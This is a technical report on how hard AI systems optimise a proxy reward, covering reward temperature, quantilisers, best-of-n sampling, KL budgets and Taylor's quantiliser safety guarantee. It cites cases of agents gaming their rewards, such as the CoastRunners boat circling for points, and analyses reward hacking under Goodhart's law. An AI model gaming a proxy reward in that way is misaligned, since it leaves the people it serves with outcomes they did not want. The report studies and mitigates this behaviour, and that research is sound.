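# How hard should an AI system optimise? Choosing temperatures, quantile fractions and KL budgets

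## What are the settings that control how hard a system optimises?

Much of artificial intelligence is search, in which a program scores possible actions or outputs against an objective and favours the ones that score well. The score may be points for a game-playing agent, while for a chatbot it usually comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Designers choose how strongly the program favours high scores separately from the objective. The program can always take the best-scoring option it finds, or it can favour high scores while staying close to some ordinary way of behaving. The strength of this preference for high scores is the optimisation pressure, and designers adjust it with a few numerical settings.

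Each setting below starts from a base policy, which is a probability distribution over actions or outputs. For a language model, this is normally the model before reward-based training; for a game agent, it can be a record of human play. The system optimises a score called the proxy reward, and what the designers want is called the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the true reward as "never observed", which is usually the case outside a laboratory. Experimenters therefore use a "gold" model, larger than the proxies, as a stand-in for it. In that paper, the gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies trained on its judgements had 0.6 to 4 billion.

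The worry about maximising a proxy is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that inflate them. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists cases from practice. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling one spot to hit the same boost and never finished the race, and simulated walkers maximised their velocity by growing long legs and falling over. MIRI's *New paper*, a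 notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Maximisation is not always harmful. In the simple model of *On Goodhart's law*, where the proxy equals the goal plus an error, normally distributed errors do little damage, but errors with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's make proxy and goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

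A made-up example with four actions can illustrate the settings. Actions A, B, C and D have base probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01, and proxy scores 1, 2, 3 and 10. The base policy picks D 1% of the time and has an average proxy score of 1.77. A full maximiser always picks D.

### Reward temperature

Write $p(y)$ for the base probability of an output $y$ and $r(y)$ for its proxy reward. A reward temperature $T$ reweights the base policy like this:

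$$\pi_T(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{r(y')/T}.$$

The sum $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Mathematicians call this reweighting exponential tilting. When $T$ is very large, every factor $e^{r/T}$ is close to 1, so the base policy stays almost unchanged. As $T$ falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring output that the base policy can produce. At temperatures in between, a lead of $T$ points in proxy score multiplies an output's odds against another by $e$, about 2.7. At $T = 5$, D's lead of seven points over C multiplies its odds against C by about 4.

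The temperature $T$ has the same units as the reward. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, $T$ has to go from 5 to 50 to give the same policy, so readers need to know the scale of the scores to interpret a value of $T$.

### Quantile fraction and sample count

Taylor proposed the quantiliser, an agent that ranks the actions of its base policy by proxy reward and draws at random from the best fraction $q$, measured by base probability rather than by number of actions. Carey gives the exact rule for a finite list. Starting from the top of the ranking, the quantiliser gives each action its base probability divided by $q$, until the next action would bring the total above 1. That boundary action gets the remaining probability, and the actions below it get none. With $q = 0.25$, D gets 0.01/0.25 = 4%, C gets 76%, B, the boundary action, gets the remaining 20%, and A gets nothing. At $q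 = 1$ the quantiliser is the base policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the base policy can take (in the example, any $q$ of 0.01 or less selects D every time). The quantiliser never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, and its safety guarantee depends on this cap.

Best-of-$n$ is the method that most people would invent for themselves: draw $n$ outputs from the base policy, score them, keep the best. If $F(y)$ is the base probability of drawing something that scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability of drawing something that scores strictly lower, then, barring ties,

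$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs from the base policy and keeps the one that scores highest. With $n = 1$ it matches the base policy, and as $n$ grows without limit it becomes a maximiser over the outputs the base policy can produce. For finite $n$, it can make any single output at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the base policy, because it can only keep an output it has drawn.

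Quantilisers and best-of-$n$ samplers use only the ranking of the rewards, so $q$ and $n$ do not depend on the reward's units. The size of the top option's lead also has no effect. If D scored 100 instead of 10, both methods would behave exactly as before, whereas a tilted policy at $T = 5$ would almost always choose D.

Exact tilting is hard to apply to language models because computing $Z$ means summing over every text the model could write, which Khalaf and colleagues call prohibitive. Soft best-of-$n$ avoids this sum by drawing $n$ outputs and picking one at random with weights $e^{r/T}$. It has two settings, $n$ and $T$, rather than one. At a very high $T$ the pick is uniform, which amounts to sampling from the base policy, and at a very low $T$ the method becomes ordinary best-of-$n$. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) cites a proof that the gap between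 soft best-of-$n$ and the exact tilt shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

### KL coefficient and KL budget

The remaining two settings measure departure from the base policy directly, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}.$$

KL divergence is the average log ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's, taken over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

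A developer can charge for divergence or ration it. Charging means picking a KL coefficient $\beta$ and training the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

Rationing means choosing a KL budget $K$ and maximising expected proxy reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) \le K$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) states the problem in this form.

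The charged version has an exact solution, and the proof is short enough to give. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it from nothing more than the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Take the tilted policy $\pi_\beta(y) = p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ and work out how far an arbitrary policy $\pi$ lies from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \ln Z.$$

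Multiply by $\beta$ and rearrange:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for every policy. The other term is a loss that is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so the tilted policy is the only maximum. Its formula is the one for reward temperature with $\beta$ in place of $T$. The KL coefficient is therefore a temperature, and physicists have long known this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Control theorists reached it in the 2000s, and Dymetman remarks that the literature on fine-tuning language models "largely rediscovered" it.

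A KL budget leads to the same family of policies. As $\beta$ falls from infinity to zero, the divergence of $\pi_\beta$ from the base policy rises continuously from zero to a maximum, so for any budget $K$ below that maximum there is a $\beta$ at which the divergence is exactly $K$. No other policy within the budget can have a higher expected reward, because its penalty would be no larger than that of $\pi_\beta$ and it would therefore score higher on $J$, which the proof above rules out. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) finds the right $\beta$ with a one-dimensional root search. In the four-action example, a budget of 0.05 nats corresponds to $\beta = 5$ and gives D a 5% chance. A budget of 1.12 nats corresponds to $\beta = 2$, with D at 37%, and 4.32 nats to $\beta = 1$, with D at 97%. The maximum divergence is $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.61 nats, at which D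 has all the probability, so a larger budget has no further effect.

The correspondence depends on the proxy, the set of prompts, and how the designer applies the limit across prompts. Aouad et al. limit the average divergence over prompts, so one $\beta$ applies to all of them and some can use more of the budget than others. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) limits the divergence on each prompt separately, so each prompt needs its own $\beta$.

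A very large $\beta$ or a budget of zero returns the base policy. At the opposite extreme, setting $\beta$ to exactly zero differs from letting it approach zero if several outputs tie for the best score, as they do whenever a checker marks answers only right or wrong. At exactly zero, any policy that produces only right answers is optimal, including one that always repeats the same answer. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches the base policy restricted to right answers, with their relative frequencies intact. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five outputs in which the three correct ones have base probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18; in the limit they get 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. He also argues that real training may miss this limit, because a network can usually represent the ideal policy only roughly, and lowering $\beta$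 then tends to concentrate it on a handful of correct answers. The equivalence between $\beta$ and temperature therefore holds at the optimum, which a training run may not reach.

(A warning about notation: Wang and his co-authors, like *Universal Bounds*, write $\beta$ for the inverse temperature, so that a larger $\beta$ means harder optimisation. Here a larger $\beta$ always means softer.)

### Reward temperature and decoding temperature

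Users of language models know another temperature, the decoding temperature $\tau$, which controls how random the text is and doesn't involve a reward. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Decoding raises the probability of each candidate for the next token to the power $1/\tau$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities don't change. As $\tau$ approaches zero the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at high values it chooses almost evenly among the candidates.

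Lowering the decoding temperature can have the opposite effect to lowering the reward temperature. If each of the four actions is a single token and we apply a decoding temperature of 0.5 with no reward, their probabilities become 66.5%, 23.9%, 9.6% and 0.03%. The system moves towards A, the most common but worst-scoring action, and almost never picks D. A low reward temperature would have made D dominant.

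Wang and colleagues combine both adjustments in one formula, with weights proportional to $p(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/T}$ in this report's notation. The exponent $\alpha$ acts as an inverse temperature on the base model, and $T$ controls how strongly the reward affects the weights. Setting $\alpha = 1$ recovers the ordinary tilt, $\alpha = 0$ removes the base model's influence, and a very large $\alpha$ leads to the base model's most likely output regardless of the reward. For texts of more than one token, changing $\alpha$ is not quite the same as changing the decoding temperature, which rescales probabilities at every step rather than once for the whole text. In most work on optimisation pressure, the decoding temperature is part of the base policy. Aouad and colleagues, for example, drew their 600 responses per prompt at a decoding temperature of 1. At any other temperature, the same $n$ or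 $\beta$ would have been applied to a different starting distribution.

### The same risk from three settings

For the four actions, setting $T = 5$, $q = 0.2$ or $n = 5$ makes D about five times as likely as it is under the base policy.

| Setting | A (score 1) | B (score 2) | C (score 3) | D (score 10) | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% | 1.77 |
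| $T = 5$ | 41.3% | 30.3% | 23.4% | 5.0% | 2.22 |
| $q = 0.2$ | 0% | 0% | 95% | 5% | 3.35 |
| $n = 5$ | 3.1% | 29.6% | 62.3% | 4.9% | 2.98 |

These settings are equivalent for the extreme action but very different for the others. The tilt barely changes the probabilities of the ordinary actions, the quantiliser never takes A or B and takes C nearly every time, and best-of-five falls between them.

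Which row is preferable depends on where the proxy is wrong. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are accurate, but D's score of 10 is an error that hides some harm. The quantiliser does better than the base policy as long as D's true value is above about −29.5, because it gains so much from choosing C. Best-of-five does better down to about −21, but the tilt does better only down to about −1.3, because it gains so little from the ordinary actions. If instead D's score is right and C's is wrong, the quantiliser, which puts 95% of its probability on C, does worse than the base policy once C's true value drops below about 0.9. Best-of-five does worse below about 0.2, and the tilt does worse only below about −7.

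All these break-even points depend on true values that the example stipulated. Khalaf and colleagues treat what they call the hacking threshold as the ideal place to stop. This is the setting beyond which true reward falls although proxy reward and KL divergence still rise, and finding it exactly also requires knowing the true reward. In practice, a designer has the base policy and the scores 1, 2, 3 and 10, and has to choose $T$, $q$, $n$, $\beta$ or $K$ without knowing which score is wrong.

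## Can optimisation pressure be measured in bits?

A reward temperature of 5, a quantile fraction of 0.2 and a sample count of 5 have different units, so the numbers alone do not show which system optimises hardest. Comparing them requires a common scale, usually information measured in nats or bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The idea of measuring optimisation this way predates the language models to which researchers now apply it.

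### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed such a count in October 2008 in a blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of outcomes and a distribution $p$ that describes how likely each outcome would be if nothing were optimising. Take the outcome $y$ that the system achieved, add up the unoptimised probability of every outcome at least as good, and take the negative logarithm:

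$$\text{bits}(y) = -\log_2 P_p\big(r(Y) \ge r(y)\big).$$

In the four-action example, the base policy can serve as $p$. No other action is as good as D, which has probability 0.01, so choosing D counts as 6.6 bits of optimisation. Choosing C counts as 2.3 bits, B as 1, and A as 0. Yudkowsky used logarithms because good outcomes can be extremely rare. For example, a person could shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times without producing a play as good as Shakespeare's. He accepted that nobody can calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to compare other methods against.

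The count depends on results and ignores effort. One reader objected that it leaves out the number of trials, and a later commenter suggested distinguishing "power", which shows in the outcome, from "effort" or "pressure", which depends on the search that produced it. A reader of a follow-up post imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts for vastly more bits.

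The same reader thought that "figuring out the “default” distribution is the entire problem, basically", since a taco is an unremarkable outcome in Berkeley but not in a desert. The objection is weaker for a quantiliser or a language model, where the base policy is a definite distribution that anyone with access can sample from, though the designer still has to choose which base policy to measure from.

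The count also includes bits gained by luck. The base policy picks D 1% of the time, and each such pick counts as 6.6 bits. Across all its picks, it averages 0.8 bits without optimising. If there are many outputs and no two tie, a base policy averages 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) whatever the scores are.

Another complaint is that the measure depends only on how outcomes are ranked. If D scored 3.01 instead of 10, choosing it would still count as 6.6 bits. The follow-up post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (May 2023) looked for a measure that also reflects how much better one outcome is than another. Adding a constant to all utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves every choice between gambles unchanged, so a sensible measure should stay the same too.

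The post's first attempt counts utility upwards from the worst outcome and asks what share of the default average comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With scores as utilities, the four actions lie 0, 1, 2 and 9 points above the worst. The base policy averages 0.77 points, of which D supplies 0.09, or 12%, so D earns 3.1 bits. Now add a fifth action that scores −1,000 and that the base policy never takes. The system behaves exactly as before, but D earns 6.6 bits. (The post describes the measure as falling in such a case. By its own definition it rises, back to Yudkowsky's count, but the objection holds either way, because an outcome with no chance of happening should not affect the answer.)

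The other candidate came from John Wentworth, who had shown that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising description length in a suitable code. Under his translation, one extra unit of expected utility equals one bit. Best-of-five raises the average score from 1.77 to 2.98, which would count as 1.2 bits, but multiplying all the scores by ten would make it 12 bits. The post ends its review without settling on a measure.

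### What quantilisers and best-of-n spend

KL divergence avoids these problems because it doesn't use utilities. It measures how much a policy's distribution differs from the base policy's, so the base policy itself scores zero, even when it gets a good outcome by luck. For two of the settings, this divergence has a simple formula.

A quantiliser makes each action it keeps $1/q$ times as likely as before. The log ratio is the same for all of them, so its average is

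$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{q}.$$

Halving $q$ adds one bit to the quantiliser's KL divergence from the base policy if no action straddles the boundary. If one does, the quantiliser raises that action's probability by less, and the divergence is a little lower. In the four-action example, it is 1.03 nats instead of 1.39 at $q = 0.25$. When no scores tie, Yudkowsky's count averages $\ln(1/q) + 1$ nats over a quantiliser's outputs. Subtracting the 1 nat that the base policy averages by chance leaves $\ln(1/q)$, the same as the KL divergence.

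For best-of-$n$, let $u$ be the percentile of an output, meaning the base probability of drawing something that scores no higher. If no single output has a noticeable probability, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The highest of $n$ draws lies below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give this same factor as the amount by which best-of-$n$ multiplies the base density. The average of $\ln u$ under the new density is $-1/n$, which leads to

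$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Researchers used this formula for years as if it were exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, the base policy is a fair coin flip and heads scores higher than tails. Best-of-$n$ returns tails with probability $1/2^n$, so it is never more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the base policy, which is the distance for a policy that always returns heads. The formula gives 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and keeps growing with $n$.

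The formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ sampling and the base policy fails as an equality because its derivation gives every draw its own percentile. A real base policy can repeat itself, and drawing the best answer fifty times is no better than drawing it once. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) compares the maximum of $n$ exponential random variables with a single one and shows that their divergence is exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Mapping those variables to actual outputs can merge different values, which can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, so the formula is an upper bound.

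The bound is looser when the base policy repeats itself more often. If no output has a base probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and no output likelier than one in a billion, the error is below 0.002 nats. But if the top-scoring output has base probability $\varepsilon$ and $n$ is much larger than $1/\varepsilon$, the error grows roughly as $\ln(n\varepsilon)$. In the four-action example, best-of-five has a KL divergence of 0.73 nats, while the formula gives 0.81. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 5.9, which is more than the KL divergence of picking D every time.

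The same authors tested a few prompts on Google's language model Gemma 9B, scoring responses by likelihood or brevity. For prompts that nearly always get the same reply, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already noticeably overstated the divergence at about 20 samples. They chose those prompts to show the contrast, so the result does not indicate how common the problem is. Gui and colleagues argue that language models have so many possible responses, each so unlikely, that the formula is almost exact. Both can be right, because the formula is close for long free-form answers but badly overstates the divergence for yes-or-no questions. A designer who uses it to stay within a budget will therefore err on the side of caution.

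Soft best-of-$n$, which picks among its $n$ draws with weights $e^{r/T}$, has a bound that involves both of its settings. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if all scores lie between 0 and $R$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-R/T}}.$$

As $T$ falls to zero, this bound becomes $\ln n$, slightly looser than the bound above. If $T$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, it levels off at $R/T$. With scores between 0 and 1 and $T = 1$, the KL divergence is at most 1 nat, however many draws are taken.

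### What a nat buys

Exact tilting has no formula that covers every case, because the cost depends on how the scores are spread. The Gaussian case is the easy one. Suppose that scores under the base policy follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying its density by $e^{r/T}$ and completing the square gives

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{r}{T}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-\mu-\sigma^2/T)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

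which is a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean that is $\sigma^2/T$ higher. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal spread is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}, \qquad K = \frac{\sigma^2}{2T^2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Doubling the gain requires four times as much KL. With $\sigma = 1$, a temperature of 1 gives a KL of 0.5 nats and raises the average score by one standard deviation, while a temperature of 0.5 gives a KL of 2 nats and raises it by two.

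The table compares some large settings, assuming that scores are Gaussian and that there are so many possible outputs that none repeats. The last column gives the gain from tilting at the same KL.

| Setting | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Average gain in proxy score | Gain from tilting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 0.01$ | 4.6 | 6.6 | 2.7σ | 3.0σ |
| $n = 1{,}000$ | 5.9 | 8.5 | 3.2σ | 3.4σ |
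| $n = 60{,}000$ | 10.0 | 14.4 | 4.3σ | 4.5σ |

Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples multiplies the work by sixty and adds about one standard deviation.

Mroueh shows that $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ is a ceiling for every method, provided that the scores have sub-Gaussian tails, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The reason follows from the optimality of tilting. No policy can beat the tilted one on reward minus $\beta$ times KL, so for every $\beta$ a policy that spends $K$ nats satisfies

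$$\text{gain} \le \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A better algorithm cannot exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on the base policy's scores.

Heavier tails raise the limit on the gain. For a class that Mroueh calls sub-gamma, with a scale parameter $c$, the limit becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2K} + cK$, so at large budgets the gain can grow in proportion to KL. The four-action example has a heavy upper tail, since D lies more than seven standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation in this example is 1.13, and at $T = 5$ the Gaussian formulas predict a KL divergence of 0.026 nats and a gain of 0.26 points, but the actual figures are 0.053 nats and 0.45 points. Mroueh suggests looking for base models with heavier tails as a way past the square-root limit. Whether this would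 help depends on what the tail consists of, because in the simple model of *On Goodhart's law* a heavy tail of errors breaks the link between proxy and goal.

All of this concerns the proxy reward. For best-of-$n$, Mroueh shows that if the proxy is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, the upper bound on the gain in true reward exceeds the bound on the proxy's gain by at most $2\varepsilon$. This limits the gain in true reward but does not rule out a loss. For tilting, he shows that the upper bound on true reward falls if the proxy increasingly overestimates as the policy moves away from the outputs on which it was trained.

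### What a single number hides

In the four-action example, the three settings that make D about five times as likely have KL divergences of about 0.05 nats for $T = 5$, 0.73 for $n = 5$ and 1.61 for $q = 0.2$. D contributes about 0.08 nats in each case, which is its new probability of 5% times $\ln 5$. The differences come from how each method changes the probabilities of A, B and C. If D is the dangerous action, the three settings are about equally dangerous, even though their divergences differ by a factor of about thirty.

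KL also doesn't measure whether a policy has moved towards higher or lower scores. A policy that always picked A, the worst-scoring action, would be 0.69 nats from the base policy, nearly as far as best-of-five. To a lesser extent, real methods also make changes that add KL without raising the score, and reinforcement learning usually needs more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain.

The starting point matters because divergences measured from successive starting points do not add up to the divergence from the first. Suppose a developer tilts a policy with Gaussian scores until its divergence from the base policy is $K$, adopts the result as the new base policy, and tilts again at the same temperature. Each round ends at a divergence of $K$ from its own starting point, but the two rounds together move the mean twice as far as one, so the final policy's divergence from the original is $4K$.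 A model that has been through several rounds of training can therefore be far from the original even if every round stayed within a modest KL budget.

Response length causes a different confusion, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each next-token choice. A small divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens, the same as choosing the best of 60,000 samples. Anyone comparing two published figures has to check whether each is per token or per response.

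Most KL figures are also averages over prompts. The formula for best-of-$n$ gives the same KL divergence on every prompt, but a trained policy's divergence can vary between prompts. An average of 1 nat could mean 1 nat on every prompt, or 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

Developers usually have to estimate KL from samples, and the estimates are noisy. The simplest method is to draw outputs from the new policy and average the log ratios. At $T = 5$ in the four-action example, the log ratios have a mean of 0.053 and a standard deviation of 0.39, so it takes about 5,400 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value. For best-of-$n$, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the base probability of the selected output. Its value is close to the usual formula when that probability is far below $1/n$, and close to the negative log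 of the probability when it is far above $1/n$. The variance can still be high if a rare top-scoring output appears in some sets of $n$ draws but not others. They have not proved their conjecture that the estimator never understates the divergence on average, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

They have a neater result for a procedure they call rewind-and-repeat, which draws from the base policy until a score reaches some threshold. This is quantilising with a fixed cut-off. If a draw passes with probability $w$, the KL divergence from the base policy is $\ln(1/w)$, and the procedure needs $1/w$ draws on average. When the $M$th draw is the first to pass, the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M-1}$ (zero if $M = 1$) averages exactly $\ln(1/w)$. Counting draws is therefore enough to estimate the KL without knowing the probability of any output.

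### Chi-squared divergence and the likelihood-ratio cap

Two other measures give more weight to the outputs whose probability rises most. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right)^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{p(y)} - 1.$$

The last sum is the average likelihood ratio over the new policy's outputs, and some papers call it the coverage. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so an output that becomes a thousand times as likely counts as 6.9 in KL and 1,000 in the coverage. Aminian and colleagues define the divergence as above. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses it instead of KL as the penalty in an inference-time method, but puts a factor of ½ in front, so the same coefficient gives half the penalty.

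Chi-squared divergence is useful because it lets us bound the proxy's error after optimisation using its error under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the proxy's average error under the new policy is at most its root-mean-square error under the base policy times the square root of the coverage. For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the coverage is 100, the average error under the new policy is at most 1.

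The likelihood-ratio cap, an even simpler measure, is the largest factor by which a method can raise the probability of any single output. It is $1/q$ for a quantiliser and $n$ for best-of-$n$. The three measures compare as follows in the four-action example:

| Setting | KL (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 5$ | 0.05 | 0.19 | 5.0 |
| $n = 5$ | 0.73 | 1.58 | 4.9 |
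| $q = 0.2$ | 1.61 | 4.00 | 5.0 |

The quantiliser has the highest value on both averages because it multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by the full factor of five. In general, a quantiliser's chi-squared divergence is $1/q - 1$. For best-of-$n$, Mroueh gives a bound of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which is about $n/2$ when $n$ is large.

With Gaussian scores the order reverses. A quantiliser at $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. A tilted policy with the same KL divergence $K$ has a chi-squared divergence of $e^{2K} - 1$, about 10,000, and its likelihood ratio has no cap, because $e^{r/T}$ grows without limit as the score $r$ rises. A KL budget does not cap the likelihood ratio either, because raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, a ten-thousandfold increase, can require as little as 0.08 nats.

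## How does a quantile fraction trade safety against usefulness?

A quantiliser caps the likelihood ratio at $1/q$, and Taylor based a safety guarantee on that cap. The guarantee concerns hidden cost, the amount by which an action's proxy score exceeds its true value. If D scores 10 in the four-action example but is really worth 2, its hidden cost is 8. The hidden cost of an action $y$ is written $c(y)$, and the average hidden cost of the base policy is $k$. A small $k$ means that the proxy rarely overstates the value of the base policy's actions by much.

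### Taylor's guarantee

Assume that hidden cost is never negative, so that the proxy can overrate an action but never underrates one. With $Q_q$ for the quantiliser's probabilities and $p$ for the base policy's, the average hidden cost of the quantiliser is

$$\sum_y Q_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{p(y)}{q}\,c(y) \;=\; \frac{k}{q}.$$

The proof replaces each action's probability with its cap, which cannot lower the sum if no cost is negative. In MIRI's summary, the expected cost of a quantiliser is at most ten times that of the base policy if it draws from the top 10% of actions, and at most a hundred times if it draws from the top 1%. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or why.

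Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better trade-off if the designer knows only that hidden cost is never negative and averages at most $k$ under the base policy. In the proof, an opponent places the hidden cost after seeing the strategy. If $M$ is the largest factor by which the strategy raises any action's probability, the opponent can give that action, $y$, a cost of $k/p(y)$ and every other action none. The average cost is then $k$ under the base policy and $Mk$ under the strategy. A strategy's worst-case average hidden cost is therefore $k$ times its likelihood-ratio cap. Among strategies with a cap of $1/q$, the quantiliser has the highest average proxy score because it raises the probability of the best-scoring actions by the full factor until it has no probability left to assign.

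A quantiliser keeps the very top of the ranking, even though the proxy may be most likely to be wrong there. In the example, dropping D and always choosing C gives a cap of 5.3 and a proxy score of 3, while the quantiliser at $q = 0.2$ has a lower cap, 5, and a higher score, 3.35. Cutting off the top helps only if the designer knows that errors are concentrated there, which the theorem does not assume.

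The guarantee also fails for any action that the base policy never takes, because the opponent can make that action as harmful as he likes without changing the base policy's average harm. Carey points out that this affects many methods that mix imitation with optimisation. If the actions form a continuum, each one has a base probability of zero, so an algorithm that settles on a single action has no guaranteed minimum performance, even if it chooses that action by a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations.

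### When the proxy can also underrate

The assumption that hidden cost is never negative matters more than it may seem to. Carey extends the guarantee to proxies that may underrate an action by up to $b$ points:

$$\text{average true reward} \;\ge\; \text{average proxy reward} - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,b}{q}.$$

At $q = 0.01$, allowing for one point of hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by 99 points. Suppose that 99% of the base policy's actions carry a hidden benefit of 1 point and the other 1% carry a hidden harm of 99 points. The two cancel, so the base policy looks harmless on average, but the quantiliser may keep only the harmful 1%.

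Carey shows that if hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harm cannot exceed $b$, the best guarantee always comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating the base policy. The maximiser is guaranteed its top proxy score minus $b$, and the imitator is guaranteed the base policy's average proxy score minus $k$. A quantiliser never takes some actions, so the opponent can hide a huge benefit in those and the full harm $b$ in all the others. The quantiliser then suffers the same harm as the maximiser but gets a lower proxy score. In the four-action example with $k = 0.1$, imitation guarantees 1.67 and always choosing D guarantees $10 - b$, so maximisation has the better guarantee when $b$ is below about 8.3.

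If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than the base policy and another less often. The opponent can make the result as bad as he wants by assigning a large harm to the action taken more often and a balancing benefit to the one taken less often.

Which case applies depends on the task. A designer who has limited what the system can break might be able to justify a bound on harm. A bound on hidden benefit is plausible when the proxy counts everything good about an action and leaves out only side effects. Both bounds are hard to justify for a system acting freely in the world.

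### Choosing the fraction

Taylor's setting, with no hidden benefits, leads directly to a rule for $q$. Let $m(q)$ be the average proxy score of the best fraction $q$. The guaranteed true reward is

$$G(q) = m(q) - \frac{k}{q},$$

and the designer picks the $q$ that makes it largest. Widening the fraction slightly adds actions that score just at the cut-off, and this raises the guarantee as long as the cut-off score is above $G$. At the best $q$, therefore, the guaranteed true reward equals the cut-off score.

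For proxy scores with a standard normal distribution, let $z$ be the cut-off and $\varphi(z)$ the height of the normal curve there. The average of the top fraction is $\varphi(z)/q$, and the best cut-off satisfies

$$\varphi(z) - zq = k.$$

The table gives solutions for four values of $k$, all in standard deviations of the proxy score.

| Base hidden cost $k$ | Best $q$ | Average proxy score | Worst-case hidden cost $k/q$ | Guaranteed true reward |
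|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 3.02 | 0.30 | 2.72 |
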